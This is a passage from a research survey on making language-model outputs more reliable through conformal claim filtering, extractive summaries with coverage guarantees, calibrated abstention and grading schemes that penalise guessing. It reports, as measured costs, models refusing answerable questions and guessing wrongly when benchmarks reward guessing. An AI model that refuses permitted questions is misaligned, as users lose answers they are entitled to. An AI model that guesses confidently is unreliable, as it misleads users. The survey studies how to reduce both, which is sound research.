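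The filter removed fewer claims when only a fraction a of the retained claims had to be true, with a set to 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for Natural Questions and 0.8 for MATH, but Mohri and Hashimoto describe the gains as small. Short answers may be one reason. At a = 0.9, an answer with nine claims or fewer passes only if every claim is true, since eight out of nine is 89%, so the lenient rule is identical to the strict one for these answers.

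Lowering the standard for every answer keeps more text but ignores differences between questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) instead let the permitted error rate depend on the question, as discussed later under conditional guarantees.

### When one claim depends on another

The filter scores each claim and decides whether to delete it as if the claim could stand alone. Even in a biography, this can remove context that a later claim needs. GPT-4's text about the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar included the claim that he had polio as a child. The filter deleted that claim but kept the next one, that he pursued sport "despite his condition", so the reader can't tell what the condition was.

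In a mathematical argument, the damage is worse because a step without its premises proves nothing. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a problem that asks for two missing coordinates, p and q, of points on a straight line. The model's second step derives the expression −9/(p − 2) for the slope. The third step begins by setting "these" equal, meaning this expression and an earlier one. Independent filtering deletes the second step, which is correct, and keeps the third, which refers to the deleted expression. Every remaining claim is true, so the answer passes the original test, but a reader cannot follow it.

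Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, under which an ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₘ is coherently factual if each claim yᵢ is deducible from the claims before it, the question and an agreed body of background knowledge. They leave "deducible" undefined because it depends on the audience. A step that is obvious to a mathematician may need a proof for a schoolchild. The background knowledge also depends on the question. An answer can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the question asks for a proof of this.

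The method uses GPT-4o to represent an answer as a graph in which each claim is a node and an arrow runs from a claim to every claim that relies on it. Each claim has a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five alternative answers, and a higher score means less confidence. For any threshold, the system keeps the claims with low enough risk, then deletes every claim that has lost a direct or indirect premise. An answer with m claims has at most m + 1 filtered versions. The answer's calibration score is the lowest risk threshold at which its filtered version is no longer coherently factual. Split conformal prediction then uses the calibration scores to choose the threshold for new answers.

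Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which filters claims independently with the original threshold and then deletes any remaining claims that depended on the removed ones. This produces coherent answers if the dependency graph is good. However, the extra deletions happen after the threshold is fixed and remove further errors, so correctness often exceeds the target and the user loses more of the answer than the target requires.

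The theorem has the same two bounds as before. The lower bound holds even if the graph is wrong, because a bad graph only produces worse candidates for the annotator to reject. This requires an annotator to judge each filtered version as a whole. It takes less work to label each claim once, assuming its premises hold, and rely on the graph for the rest, but the guarantee then depends on the graph. On MATH, Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated with the claim-by-claim labels and tested against judgments of whole versions, and both bounds held. On FELM, a set of word problems for which they had only claim-by-claim labels, they report some deviation from the target.

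The MATH experiments reused GPT-4's answers from Mohri and Hashimoto. At 90% coherent factuality, the new filter kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. Independent filtering missed the target when Rubin-Toles and colleagues judged it by the stricter definition. A coherent argument without errors may still stop before the final answer. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with independent filtering.

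Such a fragment can still be useful. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the model its own filtered solution and asked it to fill in the gaps. Without this help, the model made an error on 28% of the problems. At α = 0.05, it made an error on 10% when it started from coherent fragments and 26% when it started from independently filtered ones. At α = 0.15, the rates were 14% and 19%. These percentages are rough because there were so few problems. The completed solutions also have no guarantee, because the model writes the new steps after the filtering.

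The approach is limited to texts with a clear logical order and to models that can identify it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten of GPT-4o's graphs by hand and found that all ten met their definition, but only four of ten graphs from the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did. GPT-4o struggled with long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, in which a claim ends up as its own premise.

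### Keeping more of the argument

Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* that coherent filtering with frequency scores removes up to 60% of the true claims under strict targets (α below 0.1). They replace the frequency score with one that logistic regression learns from several features of each claim.

Such a score is difficult to learn because the filter either keeps a claim or removes it along with the claims that depend on it. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the output unchanged, so the training procedure gets no signal about which way to adjust. Hittesdorf and colleagues replace each decision with a smooth approximation during training, so that a claim can be, say, 70% present. They then repeatedly simulate calibration and filtering, adjusting the score to keep as many true claims as possible. After training,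 they use the learned score in the original filter with its hard decisions and calibrate as usual, so the guarantee is unaffected.

The learned score kept up to 141% more claims than the frequency score on MATH and up to 61% more on FELM. These are relative gains at the most favourable settings, so they don't show the typical gain. The answers came from a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and 81.2% of its solutions to the 202 MATH problems were fully correct before filtering, so a target of 80% would require no removals. As models improve, claim filtering matters mainly at strict targets, where it deletes the most claims and the quality of the score makes the largest difference.

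Another option is to stop the model before it makes a mistake. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, point out that filtering a finished answer cannot influence how the model writes it. When they applied the filter of Rubin-Toles and colleagues to a question-answering dataset, it kept only 17% of the claims on average and left many answers empty. Their own system adds one piece of the argument at a time, scores the uncertainty of everything written so far, and stops when the score exceeds a calibrated threshold.

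This works only if the score never falls as the argument grows. Otherwise the system might stop where it should have continued. A learned score can fall, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty for each new claim, large enough to outweigh any drop in the learned part. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the required size over all possible inputs, so in practice they estimate it from the calibration data. They report that models continuing from these partial arguments were more accurate, by 18.77% on average, than models continuing from filtered ones. Stopping also loses any correct steps that would have come later, even those that did not depend on the doubtful one.

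Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite target, in which the output contains every correct claim with probability at least 1 − α but may include some false ones. This suits a user who would rather check a few extra claims than miss a correct one.

### Keeping what matters in a summary

A summary of a medical record can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the patient's allergy. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, use the same machinery to limit this kind of error. They build a summary from sentences of the original document, copied word for word, and guarantee that it keeps enough of the important ones:

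P(the summary keeps at least a share β of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α.

Here a language model scores each sentence for importance, and the summary keeps every sentence that scores at or above the threshold. Suppose a calibration document has five important sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. If the summary must keep all five (β = 1), the threshold can be no higher than 0.2. If four are enough (β = 0.8), it can be as high as 0.6. The document's calibration score is the highest threshold that keeps enough of its important sentences.

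Important sentences have to stay above the threshold, whereas false claims have to fall below it, so the threshold is now a low calibration score instead of a high one. It is the score at rank ⌊α(n+1)⌋, counting from the smallest and rounding down. With 100 documents and α = 0.2, this is the 20th smallest score, and a new document meets the condition with probability 1 − 20/101, or about 80.2%. When the scoring is poor, the cautious result is a summary almost as long as the document, rather than the empty answer that conformal factuality gives.

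Kuwahara and colleagues tested this on company earnings calls, Chinese-language customer service chats, news, scientific papers and doctor-patient conversations, calibrating on 100 documents from each dataset. On the earnings calls, average coverage over 400 random splits stayed close to the theoretical bounds. With α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system removed 37% of the sentences from earnings calls, 49% from customer service chats and 26% from news stories. The summaries satisfied the guarantee but were still long. Only 10% of the sentences in the earnings calls were important, so with perfect scores the system could have removed at least 90%.

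For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to write its own summaries of the earnings calls and to retain a stated share of the important information. Only 55–70% of these summaries did so, well below the 80% target, although they were much shorter. As a compromise, the researchers extracted sentences with the conformal method and then had GPT-4o mini rewrite them more fluently. This met the condition far more often than direct prompting at a similar length, but less often than extraction alone. The guarantee does not cover the rewritten text, for the same reason that it does not cover a merged answer that contains new claims. GPT-4o mini also judged whether the summaries kept the important content, so it was evaluating its own output.

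The calibration labels define what counts as important. Kuwahara and colleagues note that a doctor and a hospital administrator could label the same notes differently and each obtain their own threshold. Several of their datasets had no human labels for individual sentences, so they derived labels by matching sentences to a reference summary or by asking a language model.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, extend the guarantee to other tasks that involve selecting sentences, such as finding the contract clauses relevant to a legal question. They show the model a few labelled examples instead of writing a separate description of relevance for each task. They choose these examples in four different ways and average the scores from all four.

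Averaging helps because the threshold depends on the important sentences with the lowest scores. If one scorer gives two important sentences 0.2 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.3, keeping both sentences requires a threshold of at most 0.2 with the first scorer and 0.3 with the second. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the threshold can rise to 0.5. Averaging would not help if both scorers underrated the same sentence. The higher threshold shortens the summary only if the scores of unimportant sentences do not rise with it.

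On all seven of their datasets, average coverage was within one percentage point of the target. The share of sentences that the system could remove depended heavily on α, as these figures for β = 0.8 show:

| Sentences to find | Share of all sentences | Removed at α = 0.05 | Removed at α = 0.10 | Removed at α = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract clauses that bear on a legal claim | 2.7% | 34% | 61% | 94% |
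| Facts needed to answer a question | 6.3% | 66% | 76% | 87% |
| Personal details in clinical notes | 13.9% | 62% | 72% | 82% |
| Important points in earnings calls | 9.8% | 8% | 15% | 36% |

A lawyer reviewing the contracts has to read 6% of the text if a 20% failure rate is acceptable, but 66% if the limit is 5%. A few documents whose relevant clauses get very low scores are enough to cause this increase, since a strict target has to allow for them. On earnings calls, Huang and colleagues removed about as much text as Kuwahara and colleagues had with a single prompt to a larger Gemini model, so prompting the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite four times gave no clear improvement. Tests with the newer GPT-5.6-terra on samples of 500 documents suggest that stronger models will help, because it ranked the sentences of earnings calls more accurately than the Gemini model did.

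The setting β = 0.8 is too lenient for some of these tasks. If a hospital wants to remove personal details from clinical notes before sharing them, finding four in five of the sensitive sentences still exposes the patient. The hospital would need β = 1 and a small α, and would have to review more of each note by hand.

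## Answering only above a calibrated confidence threshold

A system that abstains either gives its whole answer or replies that it does not know, rather than deleting individual claims. The user never has to choose among candidate answers or read a text with gaps, but the system sometimes withholds a correct answer.

### When declining is the better choice

Suppose that a wrong answer costs the user C, declining costs D, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p)·C. Answering is therefore better than declining when

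(1 − p)·C < D, or equivalently p > 1 − D/C.

Chow's rule is to answer only when the probability of being correct is above a threshold, which depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than declining. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as declining, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.5. In 1970 Chow showed that no other rule makes fewer errors while answering the same share of questions.

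The rule requires the true probability p, which nobody knows for a language model. A confidence score may rank answers well without being a probability. For example, answers with a score of 0.9 may be correct only 70% of the time. Selective prediction therefore sets the threshold using answers already checked for correctness. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for doing this with image classifiers and similar models. It evaluates a system by its answer rate, called "coverage" in this literature, and by its error among answers, the share of the given answers that are wrong.

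### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 of them and gets 50 wrong. Its wrong answers make up 5% of all questions but 50% of the answers it gave. The 5% is the joint error, the probability that the system answers and is wrong. The 50% is the conditional error, the probability that it is wrong given that it answers. They are related by

P(answers and is wrong) = P(answers) × P(wrong | answers),

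which is 0.05 = 0.1 × 0.5 in this example. A bound of α on the joint error therefore allows an error among answers of up to α divided by the answer rate. In the other direction there is no such problem, because a system that is wrong in at most 5% of its answers is also wrong on at most 5% of all questions.

A hospital that counts harmful advice per 1,000 enquiries may care about the joint error (the probability that the system answers and is wrong), but someone who has just received an answer needs the conditional error (the probability that the system is wrong, given that it answered). *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conditional error is the useful one because the user can see whether the system answered. Conformal factuality also gives a joint guarantee, since it counts an empty answer as correct. If the filter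 removes every claim from many answers, the share of errors among the rest can be well above α.

The joint error, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, is easier to control because raising the threshold can never increase it. Conformal risk control therefore applies directly. The error among answered questions, however, can rise with the threshold. If a system gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and a higher threshold removes five correct ones, this error rises from 10% to 20%.

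Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binomial bound on the error rate among answered questions. For a given threshold, they count the calibration questions that the system answers and the errors among them. The bound is the true error rate at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer is δ. With 5 errors in 100 answers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10.2%. Only answered calibration questions count, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% at the same δ takes at least 29 of them, even if every answer is correct.

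One method uses binary search to find a threshold, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding one half. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues object in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) that this search may miss a suitable threshold, because the error among answers can go up and down as the threshold rises.

### Counting how many samples agree

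Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound the joint error instead. Their introduction describes the quantity as the expected proportion of hallucinations "in the responses", which a reader could take for the error among answers. In their formula, however, the loss is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, 0 otherwise, and the average runs over all questions. The method works as follows:

1. The model, an early version of Gemini Pro, gives one answer with the randomness switched off and ten more with it switched on.
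2. The score is the number of the ten that match the first answer, so higher means more confident. The model does the matching itself. In one version, the match count, it compares the answers pair by pair. In the other, the expected match count, a single prompt asks how many match, and the score is the average of the possible replies weighted by the model's probability for each.
3. The system gives the first answer if the score is at least λ. Conformal risk control sets λ as low as the target α allows.

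With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the system may give up to 49 wrong answers during calibration, whether it gives 51 correct answers or 900.

Counting wrong answers requires a rule for comparing each answer with the reference, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calibrate this rule too. It accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference is at least β. The true number of errors is at most the number the rule flags plus the number it misses, and raising β never increases the misses. They checked 100 answers per dataset by hand. On TriviaQA, a rule that requires half of the reference's words made no mistakes, so the allowance for missed errors is 1/101, or about one percentage point.

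Their other dataset, Temporal Sequences, contains puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them. The answers are often long, and the word-overlap rule made 13 mistakes in 100. Using Gemini's own similarity ratings, with a threshold of 7 out of 10, reduced this to four mistakes, which requires an allowance of about five percentage points. At α = 0.05, the true joint error could therefore be as high as 10%. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes setting λ and β together on one calibration set, whereas Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use two separate procedures.

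The table gives results for the largest calibration sets, with 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions. The last column is approximate because it is calculated by dividing one of the two previous columns by the other.

| Dataset and target α | Score | Answer rate | Joint error | Error among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 67% | 3.5% | 5% |
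| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Token probability | 39% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 88% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Token probability | 78% | 8.4% | 11% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Token probability | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | no answers |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 89% | 14.2% | 16% |

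The joint error was below the target in every row. On the puzzles, agreement among samples was clearly the better score because it let the system answer many more questions than token probability did at a similar joint error.

With the expected match count as the confidence score, tightening the target on TriviaQA from 20% to 10% greatly reduced the number of questions answered and raised the error among the answers given from 16% to 20%. The answers dropped at the stricter target had an error of only about 13%. The guarantee held at both targets, so it did not ensure that a user who asked for more safety would get more reliable answers.

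When the system used the plain match count as its confidence score, it declined every trivia question. The count is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the system made too many errors even when it answered only if all ten samples matched. The only stricter setting was to answer nothing. Gemini Pro therefore repeated the same wrong answer in all ten samples, by its own count of matches, on roughly a tenth or more of the calibration questions.

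Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested three stricter calibration rules, meant to hold for 95% of calibration sets, and found little difference between conformal risk control and two of them. The results for those two look unreliable. With the expected match count as the confidence score, α = 0.1 and only ten calibration puzzles, they answered 80% and more than 99% of the test puzzles. Ten puzzles are too few to justify answering that many, because even ten correct answers leave an upper bound on the error of at least 26%. The table above uses only the conformal risk control results, which do not have this problem.

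### Bounding the error among answers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, adapt the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv to free text. Their target is the conditional error:

P( P(wrong | answers) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over calibration sets. If no threshold meets α, the procedure returns the lowest bound it could find, so the user learns that the request was out of reach.

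They count an answer as correct if it entails the reference, which reverses the direction of entailment used by Mohri and Hashimoto. If the reference is "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", the answer "Lincoln was born in Kentucky in 1808" passes despite the wrong year, while "Lincoln was born in the United States" fails because it is too vague. Their labels were sometimes more lenient than this definition. For example, they accepted "released in 2008" for a film whose reference date is 25 December 2008, although the year does not entail the day.

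Exact matching would be much stricter. A system calibrated with it withheld the correct answer that Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy, while the entailment version gave that answer.

People have to label entailment by hand, which is expensive, so Lee and colleagues add questions for which they have a reference answer but no human verdict on the model's answer. An entailment model supplies the missing verdicts. Since it makes mistakes, they split the error among answers into three parts:

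P(wrong) = P(wrong but labelled correct) − P(correct but labelled wrong) + P(labelled wrong).

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. The entailment model labels 25 as wrong, including 8 that are correct, and misses 3 that are wrong. The formula gives 3 − 8 + 25 = 20. Human labels provide an upper bound on the missed errors and a lower bound on the correct answers labeled wrong. The total labeled wrong needs no human labels, so thousands of examples without them can give a tight bound on it. Combining the three bounds gives an upper bound on the true error that accounts for the entailment model's mistakes.

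How well a threshold works also depends on the score. Lee and colleagues consider token probability, agreement among samples, and a rule that answers only if both pass their own thresholds. Their procedure picks whichever option works best. They also prove that if the score were perfectly calibrated, so that answers with a score of t were correct with probability t, raising the threshold would never raise the error among answers. The expected match count on TriviaQA was evidently not perfectly calibrated.

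They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, both models from 2023, on Natural Questions with α = 0.25 and δ = 0.02. With 10,000 unlabelled examples and three quarters of the human labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of the questions and Alpaca-7B answered 32%. With all the human labels and no unlabelled examples, the models answered 75% and 30%, respectively. The unlabelled data roughly made up for the missing quarter of the labels.

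The reported errors, 15.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 6.9% for Alpaca-7B, are well below the 25% target, but they may be joint errors, meaning wrong answers divided by all test questions instead of by the answered ones. That would explain why the reported error is between 0.16 and 0.25 times the answer rate for every method and both models in the comparison, even when the answer rate is as low as 3%. If so, the error among answers is about 22% for both models, which still meets the target but by a much smaller margin.

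The guarantee also assumes that questions are independent draws from one source. A later section covers methods that adjust the threshold as conditions change.

### Choosing the answer rate instead

Xu and colleagues let the user choose the share r of questions that the system should answer. They compute an uncertainty score for each of n calibration questions, where a higher score means less confidence, and set the threshold so that a share r of the scores falls below it. This step needs no checked answers. The standard ranking argument then guarantees that the average answer rate is between r and r + 1/(n + 1).

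They then derive a floor under the share of answers that are correct. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | answers) = P(answers | correct) × P(correct) / P(answers).

If c of the n calibration answers are correct, and the threshold keeps at least a share k of correct answers, the floor is

k / (r + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Suppose that half of the model's answers are correct, and the user asks for an answer rate of 40%. If the threshold keeps 60% of the correct answers, the floor on accuracy is about 0.6/0.4 × 0.5 = 75%. A random score would keep only 40% of them, and the floor would be 50%, the same as without abstention. Even with a perfect score, a model that is correct on 20% of questions and has to answer half of them can be correct in at most 40% of its answers.

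The floor is not a strict guarantee, because Xu and colleagues treat c/n, the share of correct answers in the calibration set, as the true probability of a correct answer. Exchangeability makes the two equal only on average over calibration sets. With 100 calibration questions and a true accuracy of 50%, c/n is typically off by about five percentage points. If c/n happens to be 60%, that error alone makes the floor a fifth too high.

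They also propose a new uncertainty score, which tracks how the model's internal representation of a token changes from layer to layer. It focuses on changes made by the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research links to stored facts. The score combines three signals: how much these blocks contribute, how far the representation turns, and whether it points in the direction typical of questions that the model answers correctly. The method leaves the language model unchanged but requires training a separate classifier on labelled answers to combine the signals. They used 50% of each dataset as reference examples, 30% for training, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

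Xu and colleagues tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets. They measured how often each scoring method rates a random correct answer better than a random wrong one. With Gemma-3-4B, the new score did so 86% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 70% for the best existing score. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the figures were 71% and 56%. On CommonsenseQA, the gain was one percentage point.

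Xu and colleagues' main result is an average conditional correctness of 75.0% over the six datasets, meaning that one in four of the answers given was wrong. This is a measured average, so a user cannot request it as a guaranteed level. They do not report the answer rate for this figure, although their experiments varied the rate from 10% to 90% and correctness approaches the model's plain accuracy as the system answers more questions.

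### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examined confident errors in small open models from four families (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B). The models were tested on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (TriviaQA, the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and a set of medical exam questions without the answer options). For each question, a model gave one answer, plus ten further samples for computing semantic entropy, which is zero when all samples mean the same thing.

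With Qwen on TriviaQA, many questions had an entropy of zero. Qwen answered some of these correctly and others wrongly, so no entropy threshold can separate these correct answers from the wrong ones. On BioASQ, thresholds on the entropy-based scores brought Ministral's error rate among answered questions below 15% only if it declined nearly every question.

The proposed remedy is a correctness probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. It uses the model's internal state just before the model starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be correct. Questions with zero entropy received different probe scores, and wrong answers often received higher risk scores. Phillips and colleagues then trained a second classifier to combine the probe with entropy. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a correct one rose from 84% to 91%.

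They also tested whether a system reaches the error rate it aims for. For targets between 5% and 30%, they chose the threshold that answered the most questions while keeping the error among answered calibration questions within the target, and compared the target with the error on test questions. They claim no conformal guarantee for this. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, first with semantic entropy alone and then with the probe added:

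| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Medical exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 → 5 | 7 → 10 | 33 → 41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 → 8 | 20 → 39 | 60 → 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 → 6 | 9 → 8 | 52 → 66 |
| Ministral 8B | 4 → 3 | 7 → 6 | 20 → 53 |

Adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the gap in only five of the twelve cases. Adding it to token probability helped more, reducing the gap on TriviaQA from 18–28 points to 6–8 for three of the four models. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim that entropy alone is insufficient more strongly than it supports adding the probe as a remedy.

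The individual figures are also noisy because each test set had only 150 questions. When a system declined every question, Phillips and colleagues assigned it the error rate of the unfiltered model, which may explain the large gaps on the medical questions. The models answered only 17–23% of these correctly without abstention, so a system that never answered would be assigned a gap close to Gemma's 66 points. Gemma's gap therefore does not show that users received many wrong answers.

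A calibrated method responds to confident errors in a way that depends on which quantity it controls. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. On 600 of them all its samples agree, and 480 of these answers are correct and 120 wrong. On the other 400 the samples scatter, and 160 answers are correct. With agreement as the score, the methods above would behave as follows:

- With a joint target of 10%, the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues declines everything, because the 120 confident errors alone are 12% of all questions. With a target of 15% it answers at least the 600, and at least one in five answers is wrong.
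- With a conditional target of 10%, the method of Lee and colleagues finds no suitable threshold. It reports the lowest bound it can certify, about 23% at 95% confidence if it tests a single threshold.
- With an answer rate of 40% and random tie-breaking, the method of Xu and colleagues gives about 400 answers, 80 of them wrong. The floor it reports is about 80%.

The joint guarantee holds in the first case, but the user gets either no answers or answers much less reliable than the target implies. A better score would help, but more calibration questions would not, because the current score gives the 480 correct answers and the 120 wrong ones the same value. If a probe flagged 100 of the 120 confident errors and 80 of the 480 correct answers, the system could give the remaining 420 answers, of which 20 would be wrong. The joint error would then be 2% and the error rate among answers just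 under 5%, so the system would meet either 10% target.

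## Training or instructing the model to abstain

A threshold added after training can withhold a model's answers but cannot correct them. An alternative view is that the model itself should decline when it is likely to be wrong. Developers can train it to do this or instruct it to in the prompt, and the user then doesn't need a separate score or a set of questions with checked answers. Supporters of this view would look for the cause of excessive guessing in how developers train and grade models.

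### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model infer them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, even if the text contains no errors, a model that imitates it well should have an error rate on such facts at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

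The bound does not apply to every system. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, calls hallucinations avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain.

Later training should teach the model to abstain, but the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing scores better however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for declining. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select for guessing.

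The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence level chosen by the examiner. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is the penalty for t = 2/3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. This is Chow's rule in another form: measured from a right answer, declining costs 1 point and a wrong answer costs 4, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4.

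Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Telling the model the penalty is new, and it lets one model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, calls this an open rubric. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, with an error rate above three quarters. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. With open rubrics, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

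Another experiment tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy. Suppose the safeguard turns 60 right and 40 wrong answers into 54 right, 16 wrong and 30 declined. Accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But if each right answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, the score rises from 20 to 38. The safeguard is a crude agreement score based on two samples, so the experiment supports changing the grading but doesn't show that training a model to abstain is better than applying a threshold to a score.

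The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, correctly answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy up to then. The website also says that, beyond what the model knew, it answered wrongly nearly nine times out of ten. If this means nearly nine in ten of the questions it did not get right, about 38% of all its responses were wrong, and it declined only about 5% of the questions. This is a second-hand report on a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it is weak evidence about the latest systems.

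### Stating the stakes in the prompt

An open rubric works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on the estimate. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this without any training. They prompted the model to give an answer with a stated confidence, and told it that a right answer would score +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. The prompt also listed five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. If p is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, that is, when p is above 0.7. Whenever the model declined, they prompted it again for its best guess, so they could count how many of the withheld answers would have been right.

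The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a dataset that emphasises little-known facts. The last row uses the stated confidence as an ordinary score and sets the threshold to match I-CALM's answer rate.

| Method | Answer rate | Error among answers | Right answers kept | Wrong answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 97% | 53.3% | 99% | 5% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 47% | 88% |
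| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 81% | 64% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 82% | 66% |

If GPT-5 mini had answered only when it was more than 70% likely to be right, at most 30% of its answers should have been wrong. Instead, 35.5% were wrong, so it either overestimated its chances of being right or did not answer according to the payoffs. A plain threshold did slightly better than I-CALM on this model, but I-CALM did better on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B. Averaged over all three models, I-CALM improved a combined measure of the last two columns by 28.7% over the strongest baseline with the same answer rate.

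The payoff for declining had the largest effect of the three parts of the prompt, while asking for a confidence figure kept the models from declining indiscriminately. But the effect of an instruction varies greatly between models. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%. A developer who relies on a prompt therefore needs to measure its effect on each model.

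### Why a model answers anyway

A model may fail to decline even though its internal state contains signs that it should. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using some questions that had no answer, for instance because a necessary document was missing. Just before a model writes its first token, it assigns every possible token a logit, a number that determines the token's probability. They took the highest logit among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin a refusal. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or refuse in 97.6% of cases.

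The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of these components to find the ones that matter. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all gates first towards open and then towards closed. The components whose gates resisted the push make up the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the lean towards an answer.

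Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Removing the components that favour answering made the models answer more often, because the margin then separated answerable from unanswerable questions less well. This complicates the picture of two opposing groups of components.

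Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the contributions of these components. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the margin alone, and cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. The classifier declines when its score falls below a threshold set on held-out questions. The study thus looks inside the model to diagnose the problem, but its remedy is still to apply a threshold to a better score. It does not cover wrong answers to questions that have a right answer.

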